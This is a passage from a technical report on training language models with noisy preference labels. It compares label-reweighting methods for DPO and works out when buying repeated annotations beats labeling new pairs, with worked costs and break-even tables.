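A uniform correction doesn't use the evidence that other labels provide about whether a given label is wrong. Most per-pair methods use that evidence through the model's margin, and treat a label as suspect if the model ranks the pair the other way.

The simplest reweighting method only decides which pairs to keep. In *ROPO*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) give each pair a weight between 0 and 1 and fix the sum of the weights, for example at 80 percent of the number of pairs. They prove that the best weights are then all 0 or 1, so training keeps the pairs with the lowest losses and drops the rest. The method alternates between training and dropping pairs, and never reverses a label. The team using it has to choose in advance what share of pairs to drop. If that share exceeds the share of wrong labels, the method must drop some correctly labeled pairs.

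Liang and colleagues also show why the ordinary DPO loss is a poor guide to which pairs to drop. When 30 percent of labels are flipped and people prefer the better response only 60 percent of the time, the model's predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values to guarantee that correct labels get a lower loss than flipped ones. That is hard to achieve halfway through training. They therefore changed the loss so that a pair loses influence on training when the model strongly contradicts its label, rather than gaining influence as it does in plain DPO. With 40 percent of labels flipped at random, their method's win rate fell by at most 4 percent.

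*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds ways to reverse labels and treat pairs as ties. After a warm-up with plain DPO, the method scores each pair by subtracting the average margin from the pair's margin and dividing by the spread of the margins. A high score is evidence that the label is correct, a low score that it is flipped, and a score near zero that the pair is a tie. The method uses the scores to weight three losses: the ordinary loss, the reversed loss and a loss that pulls the margin toward zero. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5 percent of comparisons against plain DPO, while the next best method won 55.5 percent.

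Because the method subtracts the average, a pair can get a negative score even if the model supports its label. This happens when the model supports that label less strongly than the average label, and the pair then counts as weak evidence of a flip. Every pair also keeps some weight on the reversed loss, so the method treats no label as certain.

### Reliability-Weighted DPO, step by step

Luo and colleagues designed their method to leave most labels alone. As described earlier, a weight w of 1 counts a label in full, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. Let g = tanh(m/2), which runs from −1 when the model is certain that the label is wrong to 1 when it is certain that the label is right. The probability of the recorded label is then

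½ + (w − ½) g

Whenever g is negative, lowering w makes the recorded label more probable. Without a penalty, training would reverse every label that the model contradicts, however slightly. A penalty on u = −log w prevents this. It equals λu − u²/(2b) until u reaches bλ, and stays constant after that. The penalty rises most steeply when w first drops below 1, so a mild contradiction leaves w at exactly 1. It rises more slowly as w falls further, and stops rising below the saturation weight e^(−bλ), so the weight of a strongly contradicted label can fall all the way to 0.

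The method works as follows:

1. Train with plain DPO to get initial margins, and set every w to 1.
2. Divide each margin by a measure of how widely the margins vary. The result, z, is negative when the model contradicts the label. Set g = tanh(z/2).
3. Keep w = 1 if z is above a chosen cut, −c. Otherwise set w = v(1 − g) / (2|g|(1 + v)), where v is the current slope of the penalty. The slope starts at λ = e^c − 1.
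4. Recalculate the slope as v = λ + (log w)/b, or 0 if that is negative, and update w again. Once w is at or below the saturation weight, v is 0 and the next update sets w to 0, which reverses the label.
5. Train on the weighted labels, recompute the margins and repeat.

This example uses c = 1, a saturation weight of 0.3 and fixed margins. A pair with z = −0.5 keeps its full weight. At z = −1.5, the weight falls to 0.81, then 0.76, and settles near 0.71. At z = −3, it falls through 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37 and 0.24 to 0. The boundary between settling and reversal is at z = −1.87.

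To test the method on a language model, Luo and colleagues took 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and flipped 10, 20 or 30 percent of the labels at random. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for two passes over the data. A separate reward model compared the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained by plain DPO on the unflipped labels. A win rate of 50 means the two were equally good.

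| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| Reliability-Weighted DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Reweighting flagged only about 30 percent of the flipped labels (by giving them weights below 1), even though the last two rows look as if it had made the flips harmless. Of the labels it flagged, 24 percent were flipped when the flip rate was 10 percent, and half were when the rate was 30 percent. In simulations where only clear-cut pairs had flipped labels, the method flagged 95 percent of the flipped labels, and 91 percent of the labels it flagged were flipped. A language model's margins are a much weaker guide to which labels are flipped than the simulated margins.

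Luo and colleagues didn't try to reverse labels in the language-model test. With their settings (c = 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005), no weight could fall below 0.54. A contradicted label at that weight keeps at most 8 percent of its normal effect on training, so the method came close to dropping the most suspect pairs.

PLC-DPO matched these win rates without identifying the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues found that it applied the same average correction to flipped labels as to correct ones. Its gain must therefore come largely from something else, and some of Reliability-Weighted DPO's gain may too. One possibility is that weakening contradicted labels, right or wrong, lets the model move further in the direction it already favors, and that the judge prefers the result.

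Two other findings support this. With 30 percent of labels flipped, the model trained with Reliability-Weighted DPO ranked 61.2 percent of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 65.3 percent for plain DPO. After a single pass over the data, its win rate did fall with noise, from 48.8 with no flips to 31.6 with 30 percent flipped. The test is good evidence that reweighting can protect the quality of a model's answers from random flips, but weak evidence that the method has repaired the labels.

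### Learned weights and weights for single words

A team can learn the weighting function instead of fixing a formula in advance. In meta-reweighting, a small second network assigns the weights and is adjusted based on how well the main model performs after training on the weighted labels. Measuring that performance usually requires some clean labels. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) replaced the clean labels with a consistency check. They translated each prompt into Chinese and back, and rewarded weights that led the model to rank the two responses in the same order for both versions.

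The method was tested on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogue data, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. With 20 percent of labels flipped, it beat plain DPO in 62 percent of comparisons on summaries and 65 percent on dialogue. On summaries, the learned weights separated the labels well, averaging 0.72 for correct labels and 0.33 for flipped ones. On dialogue with 40 percent flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network's weights barely distinguished the two.

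The discount formula probably explains this. The agreement figure for Anthropic's crowd workers suggests that about 25 percent of the labels were already wrong. Flipping 40 percent of the labels at random raises the error rate to 45 percent, where a label is worth 1 percent of a clean one.

Qu and colleagues also trained a version that used clean labels for the outer check. It did slightly better on summaries at 40 percent noise (62.6 percent against 61.1) but worse at 20 percent (52.8 against 61.6). They suggest that a small clean set may not represent the rest of the data, even if all its labels are correct. A team that pays for a trusted set should therefore draw it from the full range of its prompts.

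*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) weights individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. A rejected response may contain sound reasoning, and a chosen one may contain a false sentence, so a single weight for the whole pair is crude. The method ranks all the tokens in a batch by the probability the model gives them, then lowers the weight at any position where the rejected response's token ranks well above the chosen response's.

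On Anthropic's dialogue data with 40 percent of labels flipped, 53 percent of answers from the model trained with token reweighting were safe, compared with 38 percent for plain DPO. When flips fell mostly on close pairs, as human errors often do, the reweighted model's figure was 49 percent. Some of this gain may have little to do with finding bad tokens. With the published settings, every weight lies between 1.11 and 2.02, so each token counts for more than it would in plain DPO, which has much the same effect as raising β, the setting that scales the margin.

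Zhu and colleagues also show that, under uniform flips, slightly down-weighting suspect labels is guaranteed to reduce the error in the training signal if the flip rate exceeds the average of σ(−m) over the pairs. Down-weighting may still help when this condition fails, but it isn't guaranteed to. At the start of training every margin m is zero, so σ(−m) is one half and the condition fails for any flip rate below 50 percent. Zhu and colleagues argue that lowering weights at that stage removes more good signal than noise, which supports the warm-up with plain DPO that several of these methods use. Luo and colleagues' flags also became more precise with a second pass over the data.

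### How much one label can reveal

Better training can sharpen the margins, but even perfect margins wouldn't identify every flip. Luo and colleagues prove a limit that holds even if the team knows the true model. Let d be a pair's true margin, and suppose the label is equally likely to be the annotator's honest answer or its reverse. An honest answer favors the better response with probability σ(|d|), and a reversed one does so with probability 1 − σ(|d|). The best possible rule is to call the label flipped whenever it favors the weaker response. That rule is wrong with probability

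1 − σ(|d|) = 1 / (1 + e^|d|)

The last column of this table gives the chance that a label was flipped if it contradicts the true ranking. It is based on 20 percent of labels being flipped, because even odds are unrealistic for most datasets.

| True margin d | Honest labels that favor the better response | Chance of misjudging a flip, even odds | Chance that a contradicting label was flipped, 20% flip rate |
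|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 40% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 65% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% | 93% |

At a margin of 1, most labels that contradict a perfect model are honest judgments of a close pair. Reversing them would erase real disagreement and make the preferences look more certain than they are. A contradicting label is more likely to be flipped than honest only when the margin exceeds log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 1.4 at this flip rate.

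More data doesn't solve this, because each new pair adds its own unknown flip. For large margins, the chance of misjudging a pair is about e^(−|d|), so the expected number of mistakes among n pairs is about n·e^(−|d|). This falls below one only when the margin exceeds log n. For 19,852 pairs, log n is 9.9, and at that margin an honest annotator would pick the worse response about once in 20,000 tries. At a margin of 4, even a perfect model would misjudge about 357 pairs. If a fixed share of pairs stays below a given margin, as close calls do in real data, the chance of getting every flip right shrinks to zero as the dataset grows.

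The overall pattern of preferences is easier to recover than the reliability of a single label. In a simplified linear model, Luo and colleagues prove that their method finds the right direction even when a fixed share of labels is flipped, as long as the first fit points roughly the right way and the clear pairs get clearer as the data grow. Errors on close pairs have little effect on the direction, because the clear pairs determine it. They note that judging the reliability of a particular label requires repeated annotations or another assumption about the errors.

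### Errors that the model has learned

Reweighting is most vulnerable during that first fit, because a method that looks for labels that conflict with the model's predictions can't find errors the model has already learned to repeat. Cho and colleagues name length and confident wording among the superficial cues that distort labels, and both are easy for a model to learn.

For example, suppose the longer response is worse in each of 1,000 similar pairs. Hasty annotators favor the longer one in 600 of the labels, and careful readers favor the shorter one in the other 400. Plain DPO learns that the longer response wins 60 percent of the time. A method that reverses the labels the model contradicts will reverse the 400 correct ones, making all 1,000 labels wrong. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 raises the longer response's win rate from 60 to 67 percent, because it assumes that random flips have diluted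 a stronger preference.

Luo and colleagues describe the same failure in their linear model. Flips that depend on the content of the pair can pull the first DPO fit toward a wrong direction even when they are a minority, and Reliability-Weighted DPO stays near that fit when it starts from it. In their simulations, they tied flips to a feature unrelated to the true preference. With 10 percent of labels flipped, their method reduced the error in direction from 0.277 to 0.242 radians. At 40 percent, no method did better than plain DPO, whose error was 1.016 radians, compared with 1.022 for Reliability-Weighted DPO.

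The consistency check that Qu and colleagues use has the same weakness. A model that always favors the longer response will give the same ranking after the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. Symmetric losses don't avoid the problem either. Nishimori and colleagues' proof covers annotators who err more often in one direction, as long as they are right more than half the time in each. It doesn't cover the paper's own example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3's, whatever their quality, because that annotator is wrong every time GPT-3 gives the better answer.

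A team can use information from outside the labels. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) trains a language model to reproduce a reward model's scores instead of fitting the labels directly. This did about as well as earlier methods on unbiased preference data and significantly better than DPO on biased data. It can't fully solve the problem, because a reward model with the same bias would pass that bias on to the language model.

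Another option is to model the errors, for instance by letting the flip rate depend on how much longer one response is than the other. Luo and colleagues note that such a method is reliable only if its model of the errors is right. The labels alone aren't enough to check this. If 60 percent of them favor longer answers, the cause could be hasty reading or a real preference for detail, and both would produce the same data.

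### Artificial flips and natural noise

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from labels that researchers flipped at random: 40 percent in the movie-review test of robust DPO, up to 40 percent for ROPO, meta-reweighting and token weights, and 10 to 30 percent for Reliability-Weighted DPO. Artificial flips let researchers count the errors a method finds. They are also the easiest errors to correct, because they have no pattern a model could learn. *RE-PO*, which proposes another reweighting method, lists inconsistent instructions and differences in expertise among the causes of real noise. Both tend to produce the same mistake on similar pairs.

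These tests can also understate a method's accuracy. They count every label that the researchers left alone as correct, although the original data contained errors too. When Luo and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the labels, 76 percent of the flags fell on labels they hadn't changed, but some of those labels may already have been wrong.

Cho and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback without flipping any labels. GPT-4 labeled that dataset, so the noise is natural but doesn't come from human judgments. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the win rates against plain DPO on UltraFeedback prompts were 58.8% for PLC-DPO, 58.6% for ROPO, 48.6% for conservative DPO and 43.8% for RE-PO. RE-PO fell below 50% on six of the seven benchmarks with this model, but beat plain DPO on six of the seven with a smaller model. Because a method that helps one model can hurt another under natural noise, a team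 needs to test these methods on its own data before relying on any of them.

The clearest result for human labels is still Wang and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that reversing the most contradicted fifth of the labels improved the reward model. Correction also did better in Chowdhury and colleagues' test on Anthropic's dialogue data, where robust DPO with ε set to 0.1 improved a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate over its starting point by 51 percent, compared with 46 percent for plain DPO and 39 percent for conservative DPO.

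Gains like these show that a method helped the final model, but not that the labels it changed were wrong. As the tests of PLC-DPO showed, a method can raise the win rate while spreading its corrections evenly over right and wrong labels. To find out which labels were wrong, someone has to judge the pairs again. A few experiments, described later, have compared the algorithms with collecting these new judgments.

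## A second label on an old pair or a first label on a new pair

A team that can afford 10,000 more labels can collect them on new pairs or on pairs it has already labeled. New pairs expose the model to more prompts and responses, while repeated labels make the preference recorded for each pair more reliable. The better choice depends on the flip rate ε, the cost ratio ρ, and how the team trains its model. Differences in training are why two well-known studies reached opposite answers.

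### What a majority vote gains

Suppose three annotators judge the same pair. Each is right with probability p, they err independently, and the team keeps the majority answer. Sheng and colleagues begin with the chance that this answer is right:

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term is the probability that all three labels are correct, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. The vote changes the flip rate from ε to 3ε² − 2ε³. With more annotators, q is the probability that correct labels outnumber wrong ones.

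| Accuracy of one label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 11 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.683 | 0.753 |
| 0.70 | 0.784 | 0.837 | 0.922 |
| 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 0.988 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 0.991 | 0.9997 |

Taking the majority of three labels instead of a single label raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.784, or from 0.90 to 0.972. The gain peaks at nearly 10 percentage points when the accuracy of a single label, p, is about 0.79. It shrinks as p approaches 1, because few errors remain to correct, and as p approaches 0.5, because each extra vote carries little information. At p = 0.6, the majority of eleven labels is still wrong on about a quarter of the pairs. At p = 0.9, going from three labels to eleven adds less than 3 points and requires almost four times as many labels.

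When annotators differ in skill, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best annotator alone. With accuracies of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the majority is right 78.8 percent of the time. For the three annotators in the earlier worked example (0.908, 0.806 and 0.745), it is right 91.8 percent of the time, which is only one point better than the first annotator and takes three times as many labels. A team that knows who its best annotators are may do better to send them new pairs than to add weaker annotators' votes to pairs they have already labeled.

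### The case for repeated labels

Cleaner labels are worth collecting only if they produce a better model. Sheng and colleagues tested whether they do on 12 classification datasets with known answers. For each label an experiment collected, they supplied the true one with probability p and the wrong one otherwise. They then trained a decision tree, which treats every label as correct, and measured its accuracy on held-out items with true labels.

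In the first comparison, new items were free, so a new item with its label cost the same as another label on an old item. One strategy was to buy only new items. The other was to keep a fixed starting set, add labels to its items in rotation ("round-robin"), and train on the majority answers. On a dataset of mushroom descriptions, repeated labeling worked better than buying new items when p was 0.6 and the starting set had 100 items, but worse when p was 0.8 and the starting set had 50. With the smaller set, majority voting eventually corrected nearly all the labels, so further votes changed nothing, and 50 items were too few to learn the task well.

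The researchers explain both results by the slope of the learning curve. Labeling new items improves accuracy more while accuracy is still rising steeply with the size of the dataset. Once the curve has flattened and noise is limiting accuracy, repeated labels can help more. A team can check the slope for its own data by training on half its pairs, then on all of them, and comparing the accuracy.

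Repeated labeling becomes more favorable when new items cost money. If a new item costs as much as ρ labels, acquiring it and labeling it k times costs as much as ρ + k labels. With ρ = 3, an item with five labels costs as much as 8 labels and an item with one label costs as much as 4, so single labeling buys twice as many items for the same money. At p = 0.6, five labels per item still gave the more accurate model on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The advantage of repeated labeling grew with ρ, including at p = 0.8.

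Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues (2010), in *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers*, extended this work on eight of the datasets, with 50 runs of each experiment instead of 10. They measured how reliably the model ranks positive items above negative ones, which is a fairer test when one class is rare. This time, repeated labeling could also add new items. On the mushroom data with p = 0.6, ten labels per item did better than one label on ten times as many items, even when new items were free. Repeated labeling also did better with five labels per item at ρ = 3 and with twelve at ρ = 10. At p = 0.6, training on the split of votes did better than training on the majority answer on all eight datasets, but the advantage disappeared at p = 0.8.

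The simulated annotators in these experiments were equally accurate, made errors independently, and found every item equally hard. Sheng and colleagues list all three assumptions as limitations, and preference labels are likely to violate each one.

### The case for labeling each item once

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, asked the same question using a training method that allows for annotators' errors. They started from Dawid–Skene, which rates annotators by how often they disagree with the consensus. With one label per item, no disagreement is possible, so Dawid–Skene rates every annotator as perfect. To make up for the missing second label, they trained a model on the raw labels, used its predictions on the training items as Dawid–Skene's provisional answers, and retrained the model with the possible answers weighted by the resulting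 probabilities.

Two rounds of training were enough in the experiments. The method works because a model trained on many people's labels partly averages out their errors, so a careful annotator agrees with it more often than someone who guesses. It requires a record of who gave each label and many labels from each person. An annotator who shares a bias the model has learned will look more accurate than they are.

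If all annotators were equally accurate on a two-way choice, the retraining would put a weight of 1 − ε on the recorded answer and ε on the other. This is the label smoothing used in conservative DPO, and it doesn't undo the noise. The method's advantage comes from distinguishing between annotators. A reliable annotator's label keeps nearly all its weight, while a guesser's is split evenly between the two answers and so has no effect.

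Khetan and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best one available. With N labels in total and k per item, the shortfall is at most proportional to

√k / (1 − 2β) × √(V / N)

where V measures how flexible the model is and β measures how much doubt remains about an item's answer after k labels. Buying more labels per item lowers β, but it raises √k because the same budget covers fewer items. The bound is lowest at k = 1 when annotators are right at least 82.5 percent of the time, so the paper concludes that labeling each item once is then the best use of the budget.

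That threshold is probably too high. It comes from comparing upper bounds, which doesn't show which strategy has the smaller error, and this bound penalizes noise heavily. With one label per item, 1 − 2β equals (1 − 2ε)², so the penalty is the square of the factor 1/(1 − 2ε) in the bound for robust DPO. An exaggerated penalty for noise makes repeated labels look more valuable than they are. The proof also requires nearly 5 million labels for 100 annotators at 95 percent confidence, far more than most projects have.

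In the experiments, labeling each example once worked best even when annotators were much less accurate. One test used CIFAR-10, a set of images of ten kinds of object, with 100 simulated annotators. About a fifth of them were always right and the rest guessed, for an average accuracy of 28 percent. With the total number of labels fixed, the model was most accurate with one label per image. This may be because single labels spread the reliable annotators' work over more images. If 50,000 images get one label each, about 10,000 of them get it from a reliable annotator. If the same 50,000 labels go to 10,000 images, five on each, only about 6,700 images get a label from a reliable annotator. Once the method has identified the reliable annotators, having several of them label the same image is redundant.

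Real annotators seldom divide so neatly into experts and guessers, so the test on MS-COCO is more relevant. For this image collection, the researchers had the original crowd workers' answers. The workers had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each image, and they often disagreed. With a budget of 35,000 annotations, Khetan and colleagues again got the best model by using one annotation per image. One label per image also worked best on ImageNet, a larger image collection, with 1.2 million labels from 1,000 simulated workers.

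### Why the two studies disagree

The mushroom experiment with free items shows the conflict most clearly. A budget of 5,000 labels can cover either 5,000 items with one label each, at 60 percent accuracy, or 500 items with ten labels each. A majority of ten, with ties broken at random, is right 73 percent of the time. Under the (1 − 2ε)² discount, the 5,000 single labels are worth 200 clean labels, and the 500 majority labels are worth 109. A learner that corrected properly for the noise should therefore do better with 5,000 single labels, but the decision tree did better with ten labels per item. The tree could not correct for the noise, so the labels had to be cleaned before training.

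Khetan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test supports this explanation, because it compares training methods on the same images with the same annotators and budget. When Dawid–Skene estimated annotators' reliability from the labels alone, the model improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. When the estimates came from the model's predictions, one label per image was best. A team should therefore choose its training method before dividing its labeling budget.

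Plain DPO treats every label as correct, as the decision tree did, but if fewer than half the labels are randomly flipped, the preferences it learns become weaker without reversing. A team that uses plain DPO therefore has more reason to buy repeated labels than one that corrects for noise, but probably less than the decision-tree results suggest.

### Deciding one label at a time

A team doesn't have to apply one rule to the whole dataset. Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, score labeled and unlabeled items on the same scale, and the items with the lowest scores get the next labels. The score estimates how likely the current best answer is to be right:

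s = (w_M·m + w̄/K + Σ w_j·a_j) / (w_M + w̄ + Σ w_j)

Here m is the probability the model gives the current best answer, and a_j is the probability implied by annotator j's label. K is the number of possible answers, w_M and w_j are the weights of the model and annotator j, and w̄ is the average annotator weight. The term w̄/K pulls the score toward an even split, which matters most for items with few labels. For an item with no labels, the sums over annotators drop out. The weights depend on how well annotators agree and how often the model matches the consensus, so the method needs some items with repeated labels.

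Suppose the model has a weight of 1, each annotator has a weight of 0.6, and a label implies an 80 percent chance that its answer is right. For a choice between two responses, the order is then:

| Pair | Score |
|---|---|
| New pair, model 55% sure of the answer | 0.53 |
| Old pair with one label, model 90% sure the label is wrong | 0.60 |
| New pair, model 90% sure of the answer | 0.75 |
| Old pair with one label, model 90% sure the label is right | 0.76 |

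New pairs that are hard for the model have first priority for the next label, followed by old pairs whose labels disagree with the model's prediction. Old pairs whose labels match the prediction come last.

Goh and Mueller tested how much relabeling helps at different noise levels. They trained a classifier to choose one of four directions for a robot from its sensor readings, starting with 500 labeled items and 1,500 unlabeled ones. Simulated annotators supplied labels in batches of 100. One version could label only new items, while the other could also relabel old ones, following the ActiveLab scores. The version with relabeling did at least as well at every noise level, and its advantage grew with the noise. They conclude that relabeling appears "vital" when more than 20 percent of labels are wrong.

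The 20 percent figure is a rough guide at best. The version without relabeling also used a different rule for choosing items, so relabeling may not account for the whole gap. The classifier treated the consensus labels as correct, which favors relabeling for the same reason as in the decision-tree experiments. A 20 percent error rate also does less damage in a four-way choice, where errors are spread across three wrong answers, than in a preference label, where there is only one wrong answer.

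In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) measured how quickly repeated labels lose value on real data. They used three collections of dialogue in which three people had named the emotion in each line. They predicted one person's answer from none, one or two of the others, and scored each prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. The second answer improved the score 32 to 38 percent as much as the first.

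If a second label is worth 38 percent of a first label, it is the better buy only when a new item with its label costs more than about 1/0.38 = 2.6 times as much as a label alone, so ρ must exceed about 1.6. At 32 percent, ρ must exceed about 2.1. This assumes that labels help train a model in proportion to how well they predict another person's answer, which the study didn't test.

Wen and colleagues also compared ways of dividing a fixed number of labels among lines of dialogue. Spreading the labels evenly beat putting three on some lines and none on others in all 15 combinations of dataset and budget, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. The task was to forecast how people would label the next line, so a line without labels gave the forecaster almost no information. That favors spreading, and the researchers caution against treating the result as a general rule.

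When opinion is divided, one label per item can't show how people split. Zhang, Gong and Choi (2021), in *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation*, studied judgments about whether one sentence follows from another, where careful readers often disagree. They replaced 5,000 single labels with ten labels on each of 500 items. On one test set, the share of predictions that matched the majority of 100 annotators rose from 60.4 to 69.1 percent, and the predicted probabilities came much closer to the annotators' actual split. Part of the gain may have come from drawing the 500 items from the same collection as the test questions and training on them last. Even so, a small set of heavily labeled pairs is worth considering for a team that wants its reward model to represent disagreement.

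### A break-even point for three labels

The formulas above are enough to estimate when three labels per pair beat one. The following calculation is original to this report. It assumes that training corrects for noise, so a label with flip rate ε is worth (1 − 2ε)² of a clean one, and that the team always collects all three labels and keeps only the majority answer.

Let g be the worth of the majority answer divided by the worth of a single label:

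g = (1 − 2ε₃)² / (1 − 2ε)², where ε₃ = 3ε² − 2ε³

A pair with three labels costs ρ + 3 and a pair with one costs ρ + 1, both measured in labels. Three labels give more per dollar when g / (ρ + 3) is greater than 1 / (ρ + 1), which rearranges to

ρ > (3 − g) / (g − 1)

For example, when ε = 0.2, the vote lowers the flip rate to 0.104. The pair's answer is then worth 0.63 of a clean label instead of 0.36, so g is 1.74 and the break-even ratio is 1.26 / 0.74 = 1.7.

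| Flip rate ε | After a vote of three | Worth of one label | Worth of the majority answer | Three labels win when ρ is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 4.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.104 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.216 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.7 |

The majority answer from three votes on a pair is never worth three times as much as a single vote. As ε approaches one half, g approaches 2.25 and the break-even ratio approaches 0.6. Under these assumptions, a team that can get new pairs for free should always label each pair once, however noisy the labels are.

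The team can lower the break-even ratio by buying the third label only when the first two disagree. This doesn't change the majority answer, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. At ε = 0.2, the team buys an average of 2.32 labels per pair instead of 3. The break-even ratios for the four rows fall to about 2.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

Recording how the labels split also helps, most when the labels are noisiest. If the team buys all three labels and gives unanimous answers more weight in training, the ratios are about 3.9, 1.4, 0.5 and 0.1.

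Shared mistakes reduce the benefit of voting. In the earlier example of a shared bias toward longer responses, 28 percent of single labels are wrong. A vote of three lowers the error rate to 22 percent, compared with 19 percent if the same number of errors had been independent. More votes from this pool cannot lower it below 20 percent, the share of pairs that the bias affects. New pairs labeled by the same people have the same bias, so collecting them doesn't solve the problem either.

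Close calls, by contrast, strengthen the case for repeated labels. The table assumes that each pair has an answer every careful annotator would give. Under the Bradley–Terry model, careful annotators differ when the scores are close, and each vote gives as much information about the margin as the one before. If the team keeps every vote, three votes on one pair are then as informative as single votes on three similar pairs, so even a small cost for new pairs favors repeated labels. The remaining argument for new pairs is variety, since three votes on one prompt teach the model nothing about other prompts.

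### What labels cost

To use the table, a team needs the price of a label and the price of a new pair. Most of the price of a preference label pays for reading time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a project at Skywork AI in which fewer than 20 trained annotators checked preference pairs over about nine months. Each pair took 10 seconds to 5 minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. The team completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, so 10,000 repeated labels would have taken it about a month.

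Four studies from 2026 show what other kinds of judgment cost. Annotators for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* compared pieces of code, with and without a written explanation. For *JudgmentBench*, 51 lawyers compared or scored pieces of legal work. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* collected labels on short social media comments, and *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* asked people whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. The prices per label below are averages calculated from the pay, times and totals in the studies.

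| Judgment | Time | Price per label |
|---|---|---|
| Short comment | – | $0.08 |
| Two pieces of code, choice only | 40 seconds | €0.16 |
| Two pieces of code, with written explanation | 10 minutes | €2.50 |
| Meaning of "they", all crowd workers | 36 to 72 seconds | $0.41 |
| Meaning of "they", usable labels only | 36 to 72 seconds | $0.93 |
| Legal work, compared or scored by a lawyer | just under 5 minutes | about $16 |

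The two prices for "they" come from the same workers. The researchers had to pay everyone but kept only the answers from workers who passed their quality checks, which more than doubled the cost of a usable label. Labels from local students cost $0.69 each, more than the crowd workers' labels before the quality checks but less than after them. When a team calculates ρ, it should use the cost per label it will keep.

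Written explanations cost even more. One explained comparison of code costs as much as 16 plain ones. Explanations can show whether a dissenting annotator made a mistake or has different taste, so they suit a small diagnostic sample better than the whole dataset.

### The cost ratio for preference data

Generating two responses usually costs far less than paying someone to read them. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) assumes $0.05 to $0.25 per million tokens for a self-hosted model and lists $168 per million output tokens for GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model. At those prices, two 500-token responses would cost between a small fraction of a cent and 17 cents.

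The next table combines these prices with a few assumptions. A crowd label costs $0.50, the figure in Liu and colleagues' budgeting example. The safety tester earns $18 an hour, the rate for annotators who compared responses side by side in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026). The lawyer earns $125 an hour, the lower of the two rates in *JudgmentBench*. The times are illustrative, and the last two rows leave out the small cost of generating the responses.

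| Source of the new pair | Cost of the pair | Cost of a label | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored prompt, responses from the team's own model | under $0.001 | $0.50 | about 0 |
| Stored prompt, responses from an expensive commercial model | $0.17 | $0.50 | 0.3 |
| Tester takes 10 minutes to find a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards, 2 minutes to compare | $3.00 | $0.60 | 5 |
| Lawyer takes 30 minutes to write a realistic case, 5 minutes to compare | $62.50 | $10.42 | 6 |

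For ordinary chat data, agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers suggested a flip rate of about 25 percent. The break-even ratio at that rate is 1.2, well above either of the first two rows. A team that corrects for noise should therefore spend most of its money on new pairs, apart from the repeated-label sample it needs to measure the noise. If the stored prompts are mostly variations on prompts already in the dataset, however, the learning curve will be flat and another new pair will add little.

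In the safety and legal rows, three labels per pair are worth buying even at a 10 percent flip rate. For the lawyer's cases, three labels give the most value per dollar at that rate, but five are slightly better at 20 percent. The lawyer who wrote a case shouldn't be its only judge, because if they misread it, the mistake would affect every label they gave.

The ratio also rises when labels become cheaper. In the study of social media comments, a label from GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. Generating responses can easily cost more than that, so ρ may be well above 1 when a model does the labeling. Repeated labels are then affordable, but labels from the same model are likely to repeat the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues needed tens of millions of pairs, mostly labeled by automatic methods. They first tried generating new responses to existing prompts but couldn't afford it at that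 scale, so they used pairs from public datasets instead.

A team sometimes can't get more prompts of the kind it needs, whatever its budget. A company may have 800 real conversations in which its model gave dangerous medical advice, and it can't ethically arrange for more. Prompts written to imitate them may miss whatever made the real ones go wrong. Once each conversation has one label, any more money spent on this set has to go to repeat labels, and the team only has to decide which conversations need them.

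## Choosing which pairs to send back to annotators

Sending back the pairs with the most mixed votes can give less accurate labels in the long run than round-robin labeling, which ignores the votes and gives every pair the same number of labels. Sheng and colleagues compared the two methods in their 2008 experiments. They measured how mixed the votes on an item were by their entropy, which is 0 when all the votes agree and 1 bit when they split evenly, and collected the next labels for the item with the highest entropy. This worked for a while, but round-robin labeling was eventually more accurate.

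The entropy rule spends most of the budget on a few items. If each annotator is right 60 percent of the time, the votes on an item settle near a 60–40 split no matter how many the team buys. An item with 600 votes for one answer and 400 for the other has an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum, even though the majority is almost certainly right.

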